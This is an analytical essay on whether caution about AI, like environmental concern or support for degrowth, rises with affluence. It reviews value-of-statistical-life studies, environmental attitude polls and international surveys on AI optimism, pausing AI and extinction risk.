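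León and Miguel estimate an average VSL of $577,000 for African travellers and $924,000 for the rest, using all the trips and controlling for comfort, crowding and similar features. The Africans earned about $62,000 a year on average and the others about $99,000. Both groups therefore valued their lives at roughly nine times their annual income, which is consistent with an income elasticity of one. But *Transportation Choices and the Value of Statistical Life* (León and Miguel 2013), an earlier version of the paper, reports an elasticity of 1.77. Without the controls, the two averages are $295,000 and $1.01 million, which imply an elasticity near 2.7.

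The travellers' beliefs also complicate the results. Sixty percent thought the ferry was the safest option, and only 7 percent picked the water taxi, which had the best record. León and Miguel's model uses actual accident rates, so it treats a passenger who took the ferry because it seemed safe as someone who accepted danger to save money. The African travellers were also an elite. The Sierra Leoneans among them earned about 50 times their country's average income, so the study provides some evidence about prosperous Africans but very little about poor ones. The results suggest that income is only part of the explanation, because travellers who believed that fate governs their lives were willing to pay less for safety, and the Africans were on average more fatalistic.

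### Lives against cash in Ghana and Kenya

In 2019 the research organisation IDinsight interviewed 1,820 poor people in four regions of Ghana and Kenya. Their average consumption was $329 a person. GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities, funded the survey because it had to choose between programmes that save lives and programmes that hand out money.

Redfern, Li and colleagues, in *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*, describe two approaches to measuring how people value saving lives. Interviewers asked respondents what they would pay for a lower risk of death for themselves and their children, which gave a value of a statistical life of about $67,000 to $90,000 after adjusting for local prices. They also asked respondents to imagine choosing, as decision-makers, between programmes that saved more lives and programmes that gave families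 more cash. This gave similar results, except that people favoured saving young children much more strongly.

IDinsight's *Beneficiary Profiles* (2019) says these values are higher than most extrapolations from rich countries would predict. With an elasticity of 1.5, Robinson and her co-authors' method gives about $21,000 for someone with an income of $1,000, and most of these respondents had less than $1,000 to spend. Measured against the American VSL, the survey implies an elasticity of about 0.9 if $329 already allows for low local prices, or about 1.2 if the respondents' real purchasing power was nearer $1,000, which is again close to the luxury threshold. Stein and Li (2021), in *Using people's preferences and values to inform funding decisions*, report that communities put more weight on saving lives relative to cash than GiveWell had assumed, and that GiveWell changed its model.

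It is unclear how far to trust these figures. IDinsight's *Beneficiary Preferences* summarises a pilot from the year before, which pointed to values at the lower end of what the literature predicts. The pilot was the weaker study, since it used a convenience sample made up mostly of women and the team kept changing the questions. But some of its respondents refused to trade lives against money at all, and an average that combines them with people who will trade has no obvious meaning.

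People's behaviour can also differ greatly from their stated choices. León and Miguel cite research in rural Kenya that measured how much farther households would walk to reach cleaner water. The distances implied that households valued averting one child's death from diarrhoea at less than $1,000. They gave up time rather than money, so a shortage of cash cannot be the whole explanation. Parents may not have known how much cleaner water protects a child, or the person who did the walking may not have been the one who decided. People may also overstate to interviewers how much they would give up for safety. The true value for very poor households could lie anywhere between $1,000 and $90,000, and the lower figure would make safety a luxury by a wide margin.

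### Gambling and waiting

People in poorer societies might also resist caution because they are more willing to take risks or less willing to wait. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk et al., 2018) surveyed some 80,000 people in 76 countries about both, asking, for example, whether they would choose a sure payment or a lottery, and money today or a larger sum in a year. People in richer countries were clearly more patient on average, and the ten countries with the most patient people were all European or English-speaking. The countries where people were most willing to take risks were mostly in Africa and the Middle East. But preferences varied far more within countries than between them.

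In *All over the map*, L'Haridon and Vieider (2019) tested risk-taking with real money among almost 3,000 students in 30 countries. Students in poorer countries took more risks on average, which agrees with the affluence claim when countries are compared. The result doesn't show whether poorer people within a country also take more risks, and they are poorly represented among university students. Inferring this from differences between countries would be the ecological fallacy.

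The evidence on income and patience conflicts. In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) gave 13,629 people in 61 countries choices between sooner and later sums, scaled to local incomes. Lower-income groups did not differ significantly from others in their pattern of choices. Inequality and the wider financial environment mattered more. Taking the money now is sensible where inflation is high or a promised payment may never arrive, so apparent impatience may be a sound judgement about one's surroundings.

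Even if research firmly established that people in poorer countries are less patient, the implications for AI caution would be mixed. Impatient people would object more to waiting for AI's benefits and care less about a disaster a century away. If they thought the disaster might come within five years, their impatience would do little to reduce their concern.

### Do countries clean up when they get rich?

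The national counterpart of these personal choices is the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises and then falls as a country develops. *Economic Growth and the Environment* (Grossman and Krueger, 1995) compared air and river pollution in countries at different incomes. Levels of most pollutants began to fall before income reached $8,000 a person, in 1985 dollars. One interpretation is that people start to demand clean air and water once they can afford them.

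In *The Rise and Fall of the Environmental Kuznets Curve* (2004), the economist David Stern argued that the finding's statistical basis was flimsy, partly because two quantities that both drift over time can seem related when they are not. The result also depends on which countries are included. In earlier work on sulphur emissions, Stern and Michael Common put the turning point at about $9,000 using rich countries alone, but at more than $100,000, a level no country was close to reaching, when they added poorer countries.

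Stern's other objection, which bears more directly on the affluence claim, is that developing countries were already tackling pollution. They sometimes adopted rich countries' standards after only a short delay, and sometimes did better than some wealthy countries. He argues that cleaner technology and new rules reduce pollution at every income level. In fast-growing middle-income economies, the extra output outweighs these reductions, while in rich ones growth is slow enough for pollution to fall. Pollution could then follow the curve even if poorer people wanted clean air as much as richer people do.

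Even if the curve held for every kind of damage, it would support green growth over degrowth, because countries could reduce the damage by growing richer.

### From small risks to extinction

All the figures for the value of a statistical life describe small risks to one person or family. At the American rate of $960 for a 1-in-10,000 risk, avoiding a 10 percent risk would cost $960,000, about 17 years of average income, which most people could not raise. *Two numbers, one decision*, from the Office of Health Economics, a British research organisation, makes a similar point about climate change, saying that the theory rests on small changes in risk and is harder to apply to deaths on a large scale. It is harder still to apply to extinction, which would also kill the children and friends for whom people might otherwise accept a risk themselves. Wage premiums don't show what people would pay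 to prevent that.

Willingness to pay also depends on ability to pay. Malawi's average income in 2015 was about $1,120, adjusted for prices. If a Malawian with that income gave up the same share of it as an American to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk, the Malawian would pay about $18 and the American $960. Measured in dollars, the American seems to care roughly 50 times as much. The imagined programmes in Ghana and Kenya partly avoid this problem, because respondents were not spending their own money.

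## Polls on growth and the environment across rich and poor countries

Opinion polls cover many more poor countries than wage studies do. Pollsters rarely ask about degrowth, but they have asked about the environment for decades. Much of this research tests one theory of why rich societies might care more about the environment.

### Inglehart's postmaterialist thesis

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart proposed the theory in the 1970s in *The Silent Revolution in Europe*, using surveys from six countries. The theory begins with what Inglehart (2007) calls the scarcity hypothesis, that people prioritize their most pressing needs. Those who lack food or physical safety put these "materialist" goals first, while those who have plenty of both care more about belonging, esteem and intellectual satisfaction.

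Under the socialization hypothesis, people form these priorities in youth and mostly keep them. Europeans who grew up in the prosperous decades after the Second World War would hold "postmaterialist" values for life, even through a recession, and society's values would change as they replaced their elders. Inglehart counted environmental protection among the postmaterialist goals, so he expected more concern about it in richer countries.

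Inglehart's theory would explain the link between affluence and environmental concern differently from the luxury-good mechanism. If a clean environment is a luxury good, someone who loses a fortune at 50 should become much less willing to pay for it, whereas on Inglehart's theory they should stay about as concerned about the environment as they were at 20.

Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, used European surveys to test whether economic security in youth affects values later in life, and found no significant effect. Only economic conditions at the time of the interview affected people's answers, and education explained why younger people scored as more postmaterialist. Affluence could still contribute indirectly, since rich countries provide more schooling, but the same change should then occur in a poor country that built good schools.

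### Environmental concern in poor countries

In 1992 the polling company Gallup ran the Health of the Planet survey in 24 countries, rich and poor. The sociologist Riley Dunlap and his co-authors found widespread concern in both groups. Franzen and Meyer (2010) report in *Environmental Attitudes in Cross-National Perspective* that agreement with most of the survey's statements of concern was lower in countries with higher income per person.

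Dunlap and York later checked the result against three rounds of the World Values Survey, a long-running series of national polls, and found no consistent link between a country's wealth and its people's concern for the environment. But Loubser (2018), in *Understanding the role of post-materialism in the trade-off*, notes that in their analysis people in developing countries were less supportive when a question explicitly set the environment against economic growth. Malcolm Fairbrother of the University of Bristol compared surveys from 78 nations and, according to *Environmentalism is not about being rich or poor* (2012), concluded that poor people and poor countries give the environment as much priority as rich ones do.

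Inglehart responded by adding a second source of concern. He argued that people in rich countries care about the environment because their values have changed, and people in poor countries because their air and water are polluted. The explanation for poor countries is plausible. Loubser's figures show that the average resident of a low-income country breathes air with nearly three times as much fine-particle pollution as the average resident of a high-income one, and poor communities have organised against polluters. Franzen and Meyer also found that people who thought their surroundings were in worse condition were more concerned, although a country's measured environmental quality made no significant difference.

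The amendment makes the theory hard to refute with national averages, since high concern in both rich and poor countries now fits it. Accepting it also means accepting most of the critics' argument, because environmental concern does not depend on affluence if Kenyans want clean rivers because theirs are dirty.

Long affluence does not guarantee concern about the environment either. Dialogue Earth reports that Germans still score highly on other postmaterialist measures, such as wanting a say in political decisions, but that these measures are no longer as reliably associated with environmental concern. It reports a weaker version of the same pattern in the United States, Singapore and South Korea.

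### How the wording changes the answer

Franzen and Meyer reached the opposite conclusion from Dunlap because they measured something different. They used the 2000 International Social Survey Programme, which covered 26 countries, and combined nine questions into an index running from 9 to 45. Four of the questions asked about personal sacrifice, such as whether respondents would pay "much higher prices" or "much higher taxes" to protect the environment. Countries' average scores rose steeply with national income (correlation 0.80).

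Dunlap and York objected to an earlier index of this kind because it mixed separate attitudes, though they accepted that willingness to make economic sacrifices rose with national wealth in these data. Franzen and Meyer report that splitting their own index in two makes little difference. A bigger problem is that two-thirds of the countries in their sample belonged to the OECD and the poorest was the Philippines, so the result provides little evidence about low-income countries.

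Income itself is also a doubtful explanation for the gap between countries. In the 2000 data, an extra $10,000 of national income per person is associated with about 1.6 more points on the index. A household one standard deviation richer than its country's average scores only about half a point higher, although one standard deviation in the United States is well over $10,000. If money alone made people greener, the two effects should be closer in size. Something else about rich countries probably contributes, perhaps greater trust that the government will spend environmental taxes on the environment.

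The two camps' results can both be right because worrying about environmental problems and being willing to pay to solve them are nearly unrelated. The correlation between the two was 0.04 among more than 40,000 respondents to an early round of the World Values Survey. Answers also depend on whether people are asked for time or money. In a Harris survey of several countries, people in poor nations were more willing to give time to environmental protection, while people in rich nations were more willing to pay higher taxes.

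"Much higher prices" is also a vague amount, and it would be a heavier burden for someone who already spends most of their income on food. In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll avoided this problem by asking 129,902 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69 percent said yes. The share averaged 78 percent in the poorest fifth of countries and 62 percent in the richest fifth, and its correlation with the logarithm of GDP per person was −0.47.

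In richer countries, a smaller share of people were willing to give up a fixed percentage of their income to protect against climate change. This counts against the affluence claim, because the share would rise with national income if such protection were a luxury good. People in hotter countries were more willing, which suggests that exposure to the danger matters, but income still had a negative effect after the researchers allowed for temperature. The Conversation's *Wealthy nations overlook the dangers of climate change* offers a similar explanation, that people in poorer nations worry more about risks such as flooding.

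However, saying yes to an interviewer doesn't commit anyone to act. The researchers compared answers with behaviour and found that people who said yes gave 43 percent more to a climate charity than those who said no, but they tested only Americans. Gallup also tended to interview people face to face in poor countries and by telephone in rich ones, and refusing a good cause may be harder in person.

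Large majorities support climate action when the question doesn't mention its cost. In the same poll, 89 percent wanted their government to do more about global warming, and national income made no significant difference. The University of Oxford (2024) reports a similar result from the Peoples' Climate Vote, which it ran with the UN Development Programme (UNDP). Of more than 73,000 people surveyed in 77 countries, 80 percent wanted stronger climate action from their governments. UNDP adds that 79 percent wanted rich countries to give poorer ones more help. These answers count against any claim that only the rich care about the climate, but they don't show what people would give up to protect it.

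### Choosing between the environment and growth

The World Values Survey asks people to choose between giving priority to the environment, "even if it causes slower economic growth and some loss of jobs", and putting growth and jobs first, even if the environment suffers to some extent. Whiteley reports in *The climate change trap* that 57 percent of nearly 88,000 respondents in the 2017–2022 round chose the environment and 40 percent chose growth.

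The affluence claim has more support here. People in poorer countries chose growth more often, but the correlation between GDP per person and the share choosing growth was −0.35, which accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation between countries. Whiteley does not sort countries into the World Bank's income groups, and individual results show that such groups would predict opinion poorly. In the World Values Survey's *Protecting environment vs. Economic growth* (2023), 68 percent of Chinese respondents chose the environment. The survey's figures for Germany, Chile and the United States were 63, 54 and 53 percent. China was the only one of the four below the high-income group.

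Statista's *Earth or Economy* lists Viet Nam, then a lower-middle-income country, among the countries with the most support for the environment. In Lebanon and Argentina, both richer than Viet Nam at the time, more people chose growth than the environment. Respondents in China and Viet Nam may have been repeating government policy, since China's premier had declared a "war against pollution" in 2014. If so, their answers are less informative, but they still don't support the affluence claim.

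Regional results are just as mixed. Researchers at the University of Vermont combined two international surveys covering 92 countries and found that nearly 58 percent of people put the environment ahead of growth. Support was strongest in Western Europe, Southeast Asia, the Americas, Australia and New Zealand, and weaker in Africa, the Middle East, Central Asia and Eastern Europe. The researchers suggest that lower affluence might explain this. That explanation fits Africa but not Eastern Europe, most of which is richer than most of Southeast Asia.

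Many people give economic growth and environmental protection equal priority when a poll offers that option. GlobeScan's *Public Opinion Is Moving beyond Growth at Any Cost* describes a 2025 poll in 15 countries in which an average of 48 percent did so, including 59 percent in Nigeria, 50 percent in the United States and 48 percent in India. GlobeScan presents this as a threefold rise since 2017, but it had switched from in-person and telephone interviews to an online survey, so the trend is unreliable. An online poll in Nigeria also misses people without internet access, who tend to be poorer.

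The Green Economy Coalition, which campaigns for a green transition, reports much higher figures. In its *Global Attitudes to Green Economy* (2024), 71 percent preferred stronger environmental protection even if it slowed growth. Its *Global Green Attitudes Survey 2025* (2025) put the figure at 84 percent. Opinion rarely moves that far in a year, so the rise more likely reflects a change in the questions or the sample.

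### Slower growth and lower living standards

These questions do not measure support for degrowth, as the University of Vermont researchers warn about their own results. Someone willing to accept 2 percent growth instead of 3 can choose the environment and still oppose shrinking the economy. Drews, Antal and van den Bergh (2018) found that more people in Europe and the United States considered growth and environmental protection compatible than incompatible.

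A better test is the question in Franzen and Meyer's index about whether people would accept cuts in their standard of living to protect the environment.

| Very or fairly willing to accept cuts | 1993 | 2000 | Growth in GDP per person, 1993–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 20% |
| Germany | 47% | 37% | 12% |
| Japan | 44% | 41% | 8% |

A minority of people were willing in each of the three rich countries, and their share fell as incomes rose. If the affluence claim were right, the share should have risen, though the period is short and other things changed during it.

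### Richer and poorer people in the same country

Whiteley describes the people who chose growth as mostly poor people from developing countries. That description is based on national averages, which show where these people live but not whether they are poor by local standards. Inferring individuals' poverty from national averages is an ecological fallacy, and the same mistake is easy to make with polls on AI.

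*The wealth of nations matters* (2024) compares richer and poorer households within each country, using the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which together covered 74 countries between 2017 and 2022. In wealthy countries, affluent people were far more likely than others to put the environment ahead of growth. In poorer countries, household income made almost no difference. Franzen and Meyer's finding that richer individuals are more concerned about the environment is consistent with this, since most of the countries they studied were rich. The University of Vermont's researchers even found some non-Western countries where lower-income groups were greener.

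Affluent people in rich countries favour growth less than poorer people there do, as the affluence claim predicts. But the scarcity hypothesis implies that income should matter at least as much in poor countries, where it often determines whether a family has enough to eat. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that even well-off people in poor countries don't feel secure enough to stop worrying about growth. Household income is also harder to measure where many people farm or work informally, which could hide a real effect of income.

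Loubser's study, which compares Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa with Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, suggests another explanation. Postmaterialists in the richer countries tended to favour the environment, but where GDP per person was relatively low they tended to favour growth, perhaps because they saw it as a way to reduce poverty. People with similar values may therefore want different policies depending on what their country needs, so a comfortable professional in Delhi who cares about strangers' welfare as much as one in Amsterdam does might conclude that India should grow faster.

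According to *The wealth of nations matters*, policies that impede growth could face insurmountable public opposition in rich countries, because opinion there divides sharply by income and political orientation.

### Degrowth by name and by description

In *Assessing public support for degrowth*, Krpan, Basso and colleagues (2025) analysed answers about degrowth itself from 5,454 adults in the United Kingdom and the United States, recruited online to match each country's population in age, gender and ethnicity. In one of two experiments, they randomly assigned each person to see a description of the degrowth proposal, a label, or both.

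| What people saw | Support in the UK | Support in the US |
|---|---|---|
| The word "degrowth" alone | 20% | 13% |
| The proposal without a label | 82% | 72% |
| The proposal labelled "degrowth" | 74% | 68% |
| The proposal labelled "ecosocialism" | 75% | 67% |
| The proposal labelled "wellbeing economy" | 84% | 72% |

The label "degrowth" is clearly unpopular on its own, but adding it to the description reduced support by only 8 percentage points in the UK and 4 in the US. Krpan and his co-authors conclude that people can overcome their dislike of the word once they know what it stands for.

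It is less clear whether respondents would support the policy in practice. According to Jason Hickel's *How popular is ecosocialist transformation?*, the proposal included scaling down "damaging and unnecessary" production, cutting the purchasing power of the rich, universal public services and a public job guarantee. Few people defend unnecessary production, and most do not think of themselves as rich, so respondents could like the package for its public services without accepting any loss of their own. In a 2000 poll, only 29 percent of Americans were willing to accept a cut in their own standard of living. The proposal's average score was only a little above 5 on a seven-point scale, which corresponds to "somewhat support". Hickel and Giorgos Kallis, two of the study's authors, are prominent advocates of degrowth. That is no reason to reject the data, but a critic's description of the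 proposal would probably have scored lower.

The study is more damaging to the idea that affluence causes support for degrowth. LSE's *First comprehensive investigation shows large support for core ideas of ‘degrowth’* (2025) reports that support was not significantly predicted by annual income, satisfaction with income, or feelings of security, which Inglehart's theory emphasizes. The best predictors were a drive to tackle global problems and a belief that nature is fragile. The researchers measured 74 characteristics and could have missed a small effect of income, and their sample cannot show what would happen at incomes far below British or American ones.

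There appears to be no comparable survey of the general public in a lower-income country. Kallis calls the British and American study the first to test the popularity of the full proposal. The nearest substitute is a survey of nearly 800 climate policy researchers around the world. Resilience's *How popular are post-growth and post-capitalist ideas* (2023) says that 73 percent of them, and 86 percent of those in the European Union, supported degrowth or a-growth, which is neutral about GDP. Eco-Business' *Climate experts from Global South cool on degrowth* reports that researchers from emerging economies such as Brazil, India and China differed starkly from the Europeans. This supports the affluence claim for experts, but climate researchers in India are not poor or typical of the Indian public, and combining degrowth with a-growth hides how many researchers wanted economies to shrink.

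A survey in Kenya or Bangladesh would also need separate questions about degrowth in rich countries and degrowth at home, because the proposal shown to British and American respondents covered only production in high-income countries.

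## Polls on AI across rich and poor countries

Pollsters have asked about AI in dozens of countries, but nobody has polled on degrowth that widely. Most of the AI questions concern products in daily life, and someone who likes using a chatbot may still want governments to slow the training of later models. Only a few international polls have asked about pausing AI development, losing control of AI, or human extinction, and their results differ considerably from those on general attitudes toward AI.

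### Hopes and nervousness

The French polling company Ipsos runs a yearly survey called the AI Monitor. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) summarises the fifth edition, for which the company questioned 23,532 adults in 32 countries in March and April 2026. Respondents said whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and whether such products make them nervous.

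| Share who agree | Among the higher results | Among the lower results |
|---|---|---|
| More benefits than drawbacks | China 85%, India 80% | Germany 37%, Canada 34% |
| AI products make me nervous | Canada 67%, India 63% | Japan 31%, Israel 30% |

People in China and India are far more positive about AI's benefits than people in Germany and Canada, which fits the claim that caution about AI reflects affluence. But nervousness does not follow income. Indians are almost as nervous as Canadians, although they are more than twice as likely to see net benefits, and people in Japan and Israel, both rich countries, are about half as nervous as Indians. Ipsos reports that the same people often feel both excited and nervous, so high hopes in a poor country do not mean that its people are unworried.

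The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found a similar split in a 2025 survey of 47 countries. According to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, half of respondents in emerging economies thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 38 percent in advanced economies. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for education and age, which matters because poorer countries have younger populations. People in both groups of countries had similar views of the risks but differed in how much benefit they expected from AI and had already experienced.

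Ipsos suggests that people in countries with a strong position want to protect it, while people in other countries hope AI will improve theirs. This is close to the affluence claim, except that people in rich countries would be cautious because they have less to gain, not because they value safety more. If so, people in a poor country who expected little from AI should be as cautious as those in a rich one. Singapore is one exception to the explanation. It is one of the world's richest countries, yet Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) groups it with the optimistic countries of Southeast Asia.

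In June 2026 Public First, a London consultancy, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that Nigerians were the most likely, on balance, to think AI would make society better, followed by people in Viet Nam, India and Brazil. Americans and Canadians were the most negative, followed by the French, the British and the Germans.

Opinion can also change much faster than income. According to Stanford HAI, nervousness about AI in India rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise in any country surveyed, while excitement rose by 2 points. In the United States, net sentiment fell from strongly positive to barely positive in two years, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. Neither country's income changed enough in that time to explain these shifts.

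### Differences among rich countries

Equally rich countries differ in how wary they are of AI, which suggests that affluence is not the main cause. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* describes an August 2025 survey in which the English-speaking countries were more negative in all 17 areas covered. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* likewise groups the United States with Canada, Australia and Great Britain as more nervous and less excited about AI than other countries.

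One possible reason is that much of the public argument about AI is in English, so British and Australian readers can follow warnings from American researchers and companies without translation. If so, exposure to the warnings would matter more than wealth, and wariness could spread to poorer countries where many people read English. None of these surveys tests this explanation.

Trust in government may also explain why concern about AI differs between countries. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) presents a survey of 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. It found that 89 percent of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 percent of Americans and 22 percent of Greeks. India had one of the lowest shares of people who were mainly concerned about AI, while the United States and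 Greece had two of the highest. People who were enthusiastic about AI were generally also more trusting, although their enthusiasm may cause the trust rather than result from it.

### Richer countries and richer people

When Ipsos compares individuals, those with higher incomes are the least nervous about AI and the most positive. Poushter and colleagues find a similar pattern for education in Pew's survey, with more concern among people with less schooling. Concluding from the national averages that wealth makes people wary of AI would therefore be an ecological fallacy.

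Both results can be true, as these invented figures show. Suppose half the people in each country have higher incomes and half have lower ones.

| Share who are nervous about AI | Lower-income people | Higher-income people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 65% | 55% | 60% |
| Poor country | 45% | 35% | 40% |

People in the rich country are more nervous about AI on average, but within each country richer people are less nervous. If everyone in the poor country became richer and nothing else changed, nervousness there would fall, so something other than personal income must make people in the rich country more nervous.

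This is a problem for the idea that affluence causes caution. The luxury-good mechanism works through a person's own consumption, so it should make rich Canadians more cautious about AI than poor Canadians, but rich Canadians are less cautious in their general feelings about AI.

A defender of the affluence claim has two reasonable replies. One is that affluence may affect a whole society. A rich country's newspapers, trade unions and regulators can spread doubts about AI to its poor residents too, and postmaterialist values, if they exist, might spread similarly. The other is that richer people gain more from AI, which could hide their greater concern for safety. In the 2026 AI Monitor, 70 percent of higher-income workers said AI had saved them time at work in the past year, compared with 60 percent of middle-income and 54 percent of low-income workers. To separate the effect of affluence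 from that of expected benefits, a pollster would have to compare richer and poorer people who expect the same benefits.

The individual results are evidence against the idea that affluence causes general unease about AI. They are only indirect evidence about support for a slowdown, because nervousness about AI products is not the same as caution about AI.

In 18 of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, older adults were more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned about AI, although Bostrom's reasoning about life-extending medicine implies that older people should want advanced AI sooner. Pew asked about AI in daily life and did not mention longer lives, so this does not refute his reasoning, but few people seem to apply it unprompted.

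### What people in Kenya and India have heard

Pew interviewed people in person in Kenya, Nigeria, India and seven other countries, so its survey also reached people without internet access. Only 12 percent of Kenyans and 14 percent of Indians had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with about half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States. Kenya and India were the only countries where fewer than half had heard even a little. The correlation between GDP per person and the share who had heard a lot was 0.81, so GDP per person statistically accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in that share.

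The survey gives a less cheerful picture of poorer countries than the online polls do.

| | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| Kenya | 31% | 43% | 17% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% |

Concern outweighed excitement in all three lower-income countries. South Korea and Israel, both high-income, were the only countries where more people leaned towards excitement. About a quarter of Indians and a fifth of Nigerians gave none of the three answers, which makes both concern and excitement look lower there. Americans were more concerned than people in any of the three lower-income countries, by a wider margin than the missing answers could explain.

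In Ipsos's survey, by contrast, 80 percent of Indians saw more benefits than drawbacks. The surveys asked different questions and reached different kinds of people. Online panels in poor countries over-represent city dwellers and the well educated, and Pew found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI. Using an online panel makes little difference in Canada, where nearly everyone uses the internet, but in India it probably exaggerates the country's optimism and therefore the contrast between poor and rich countries.

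### Support for a pause

The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, published the most quoted international figures on pausing AI. Their *Existential threats* puts support for pausing AI development at 79 percent in China and 68 percent in France. These figures come from earlier research by others, which The Elders do not name. The group's own survey, in August 2024, covered 10,659 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia. Of these, 60 percent considered AI a significant threat and 65 percent wanted more international governance of it.

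The likely source is a survey that Ipsos ran for the French insurer AXA in May and June 2023. Ipsos' *Future Risks Survey 2023* (2023) also reports 79 percent for China. But it reports 66 percent for France and an average of 68 percent for Europe, so The Elders may have copied the wrong line. Respondents said whether they agreed that "There is a need for a break in AI and disruptive technologies research". Ipsos used online panels to poll about a thousand adults in Mexico and nearly 20,000 across all 15 places, with quotas for gender, age, occupation, region and size of town.

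| | Income group in 2023 | Agree on a break | Totally agree | Technology creates more risks than it solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Upper-middle | 83% | 31% | 47% |
| China | Upper-middle | 79% | 22% | 57% |
| United States | High | 74% | 28% | 49% |
| United Kingdom | High | 73% | 21% | 49% |
| Morocco | Lower-middle | 69% | 26% | 59% |
| Nigeria | Lower-middle | 68% | 30% | 55% |
| France | High | 66% | 23% | 52% |
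| Germany | High | 63% | 21% | 38% |
| Japan | High | 38% | 4% | 47% |

Support for a break was essentially the same at both ends of the income scale. By this reference's calculation, the eleven high-income places in the survey average 67 percent, or 70 percent without Japan, and Nigeria and Morocco average between 68 and 69 percent. Moroccans and Nigerians were also more likely than people in any of the high-income places to think that technology creates more risks than it solves. Nigerians were unusually divided about a break. Thirty percent totally agreed, among the highest shares in the survey, and 11 percent totally disagreed, the joint highest. Kenya and India were not in the survey.

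Respondents also ranked future risks by their likely effect on society. AI and big data came eighth in the two African countries and was not in the top ten in Europe. This counts against the claim that worry about AI is mainly a concern of rich societies, although the category covers privacy as well as catastrophe.

Ipsos also put the question about a break to more than 3,000 risk specialists from AXA and its professional network, mainly clients and brokers. This allows a comparison between people who do similar work in richer and poorer countries, though those in poorer countries are presumably well paid by local standards. Agreement was 82 percent in Indonesia and 75 percent in both Egypt and the Philippines, but 59 percent in the United States, 43 percent in Germany and 40 percent in France. Professionals in several poorer countries thus accepted the idea of a break more readily than their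 counterparts in western Europe. However, the national samples are small, and agreement reached 78 percent in South Korea, a rich country, so the figures don't show that poverty makes risk specialists cautious.

The question does not clearly measure caution about AI. It grouped AI with "disruptive technologies", which in the survey included quantum computing, 3D printing and the metaverse. It did not specify how long the break would last or who would have to stop. It also gave no reason for the break, although The Elders attribute the French result to concern about work and surveillance.

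The agree-or-disagree format is another weakness, because some people tend to agree with any statement they see, and this habit is more common in some countries than in others. It may have affected the Chinese results. A majority in China agreed in 2023 that technology creates more risks than it solves, and a larger majority agreed in 2026 that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. Opinion may have changed, or the Chinese may distinguish AI from other technology, but a habit of agreeing would produce the same answers. If that habit is stronger in Nigeria than in Germany, real support for a break in Nigeria is lower than 68 percent.

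The survey is also old. Ipsos carried it out a few months after the release of ChatGPT, when public awareness of AI was only beginning to spread. According to AXA (2023), AI had just jumped from 14th to 4th place in the specialists' ranking of risks, and about a third of the specialists who chose it were mainly worried about a threat to humanity's existence. By 2026 AI had overtaken climate change as the specialists' top concern. The public's answers to the question about a break may have changed as well.

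### Extinction and loss of control

Pollsters have mostly asked people in rich countries about the risk of extinction from AI. The UK government asked people in several countries whether "mitigating the risk of extinction should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement ranged from 40 percent in Germany to 56 percent in South Korea, both high-income countries. In nearly all the countries surveyed, more than half of respondents worried about humans losing control of AI.

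In September 2026, Politico published a poll from the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France. Between 55 and 65 percent of respondents in each country rated the risk that AI would destroy humanity as moderate, substantial or almost inevitable, according to Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*. On average, 12 percent thought it almost inevitable. Politico found that party preference made little difference. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a similar American result the same month, after warnings from industry figures.

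People who rate the risk of extinction from AI as moderate or high may still worry more about other threats, such as nuclear war or a pandemic. In YouGov's survey a year earlier, an AI apocalypse ranked low among likely causes of human extinction.

The best recent evidence on fear of losing control of AI in poorer countries is the Public First poll, which included Nigeria, India, Indonesia, Viet Nam, South Africa, Brazil and Mexico. Zhang and Johnson report that loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common concerns across the whole sample, along with job losses and misuse. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Zhang and Johnson do not report this concern by country, so Canadians and Americans could account for much of the fear, and it is unclear how common it is among Nigerians, despite their optimism about AI.

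GlobeScan, an international polling company, provides results for each country, though on a vaguer question. In July and August 2025 it asked 31,960 people online in 33 markets how serious a problem "the dangers of artificial intelligence" were. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* gives the answers of Generation Z, people born since about the late 1990s. The averages below are this reference's own calculation and give every country equal weight.

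| Income group in 2025 | Countries or territories | Average "very serious" | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-middle | 6 | 28% | Viet Nam 19% to India 40% |
| Upper-middle | 10 | 27% | Thailand 12% to Indonesia and South Africa 39% |
| High | 17 | 24% | Japan 12% to United States 40% |

Young people in poorer countries were at least as likely as those in rich ones to consider the dangers very serious. India and the United States tied for the highest share, Kenya matched Australia at 34 percent, and Nigeria, at 28 percent, was just above Canada. Concern varied far more within the income groups than between them. English is widely used in five of the six most concerned countries (India, the United States, South Africa, Kenya and Australia), which fits the idea that people pick up worries from English-language media, though the sixth, Indonesia, is an exception.

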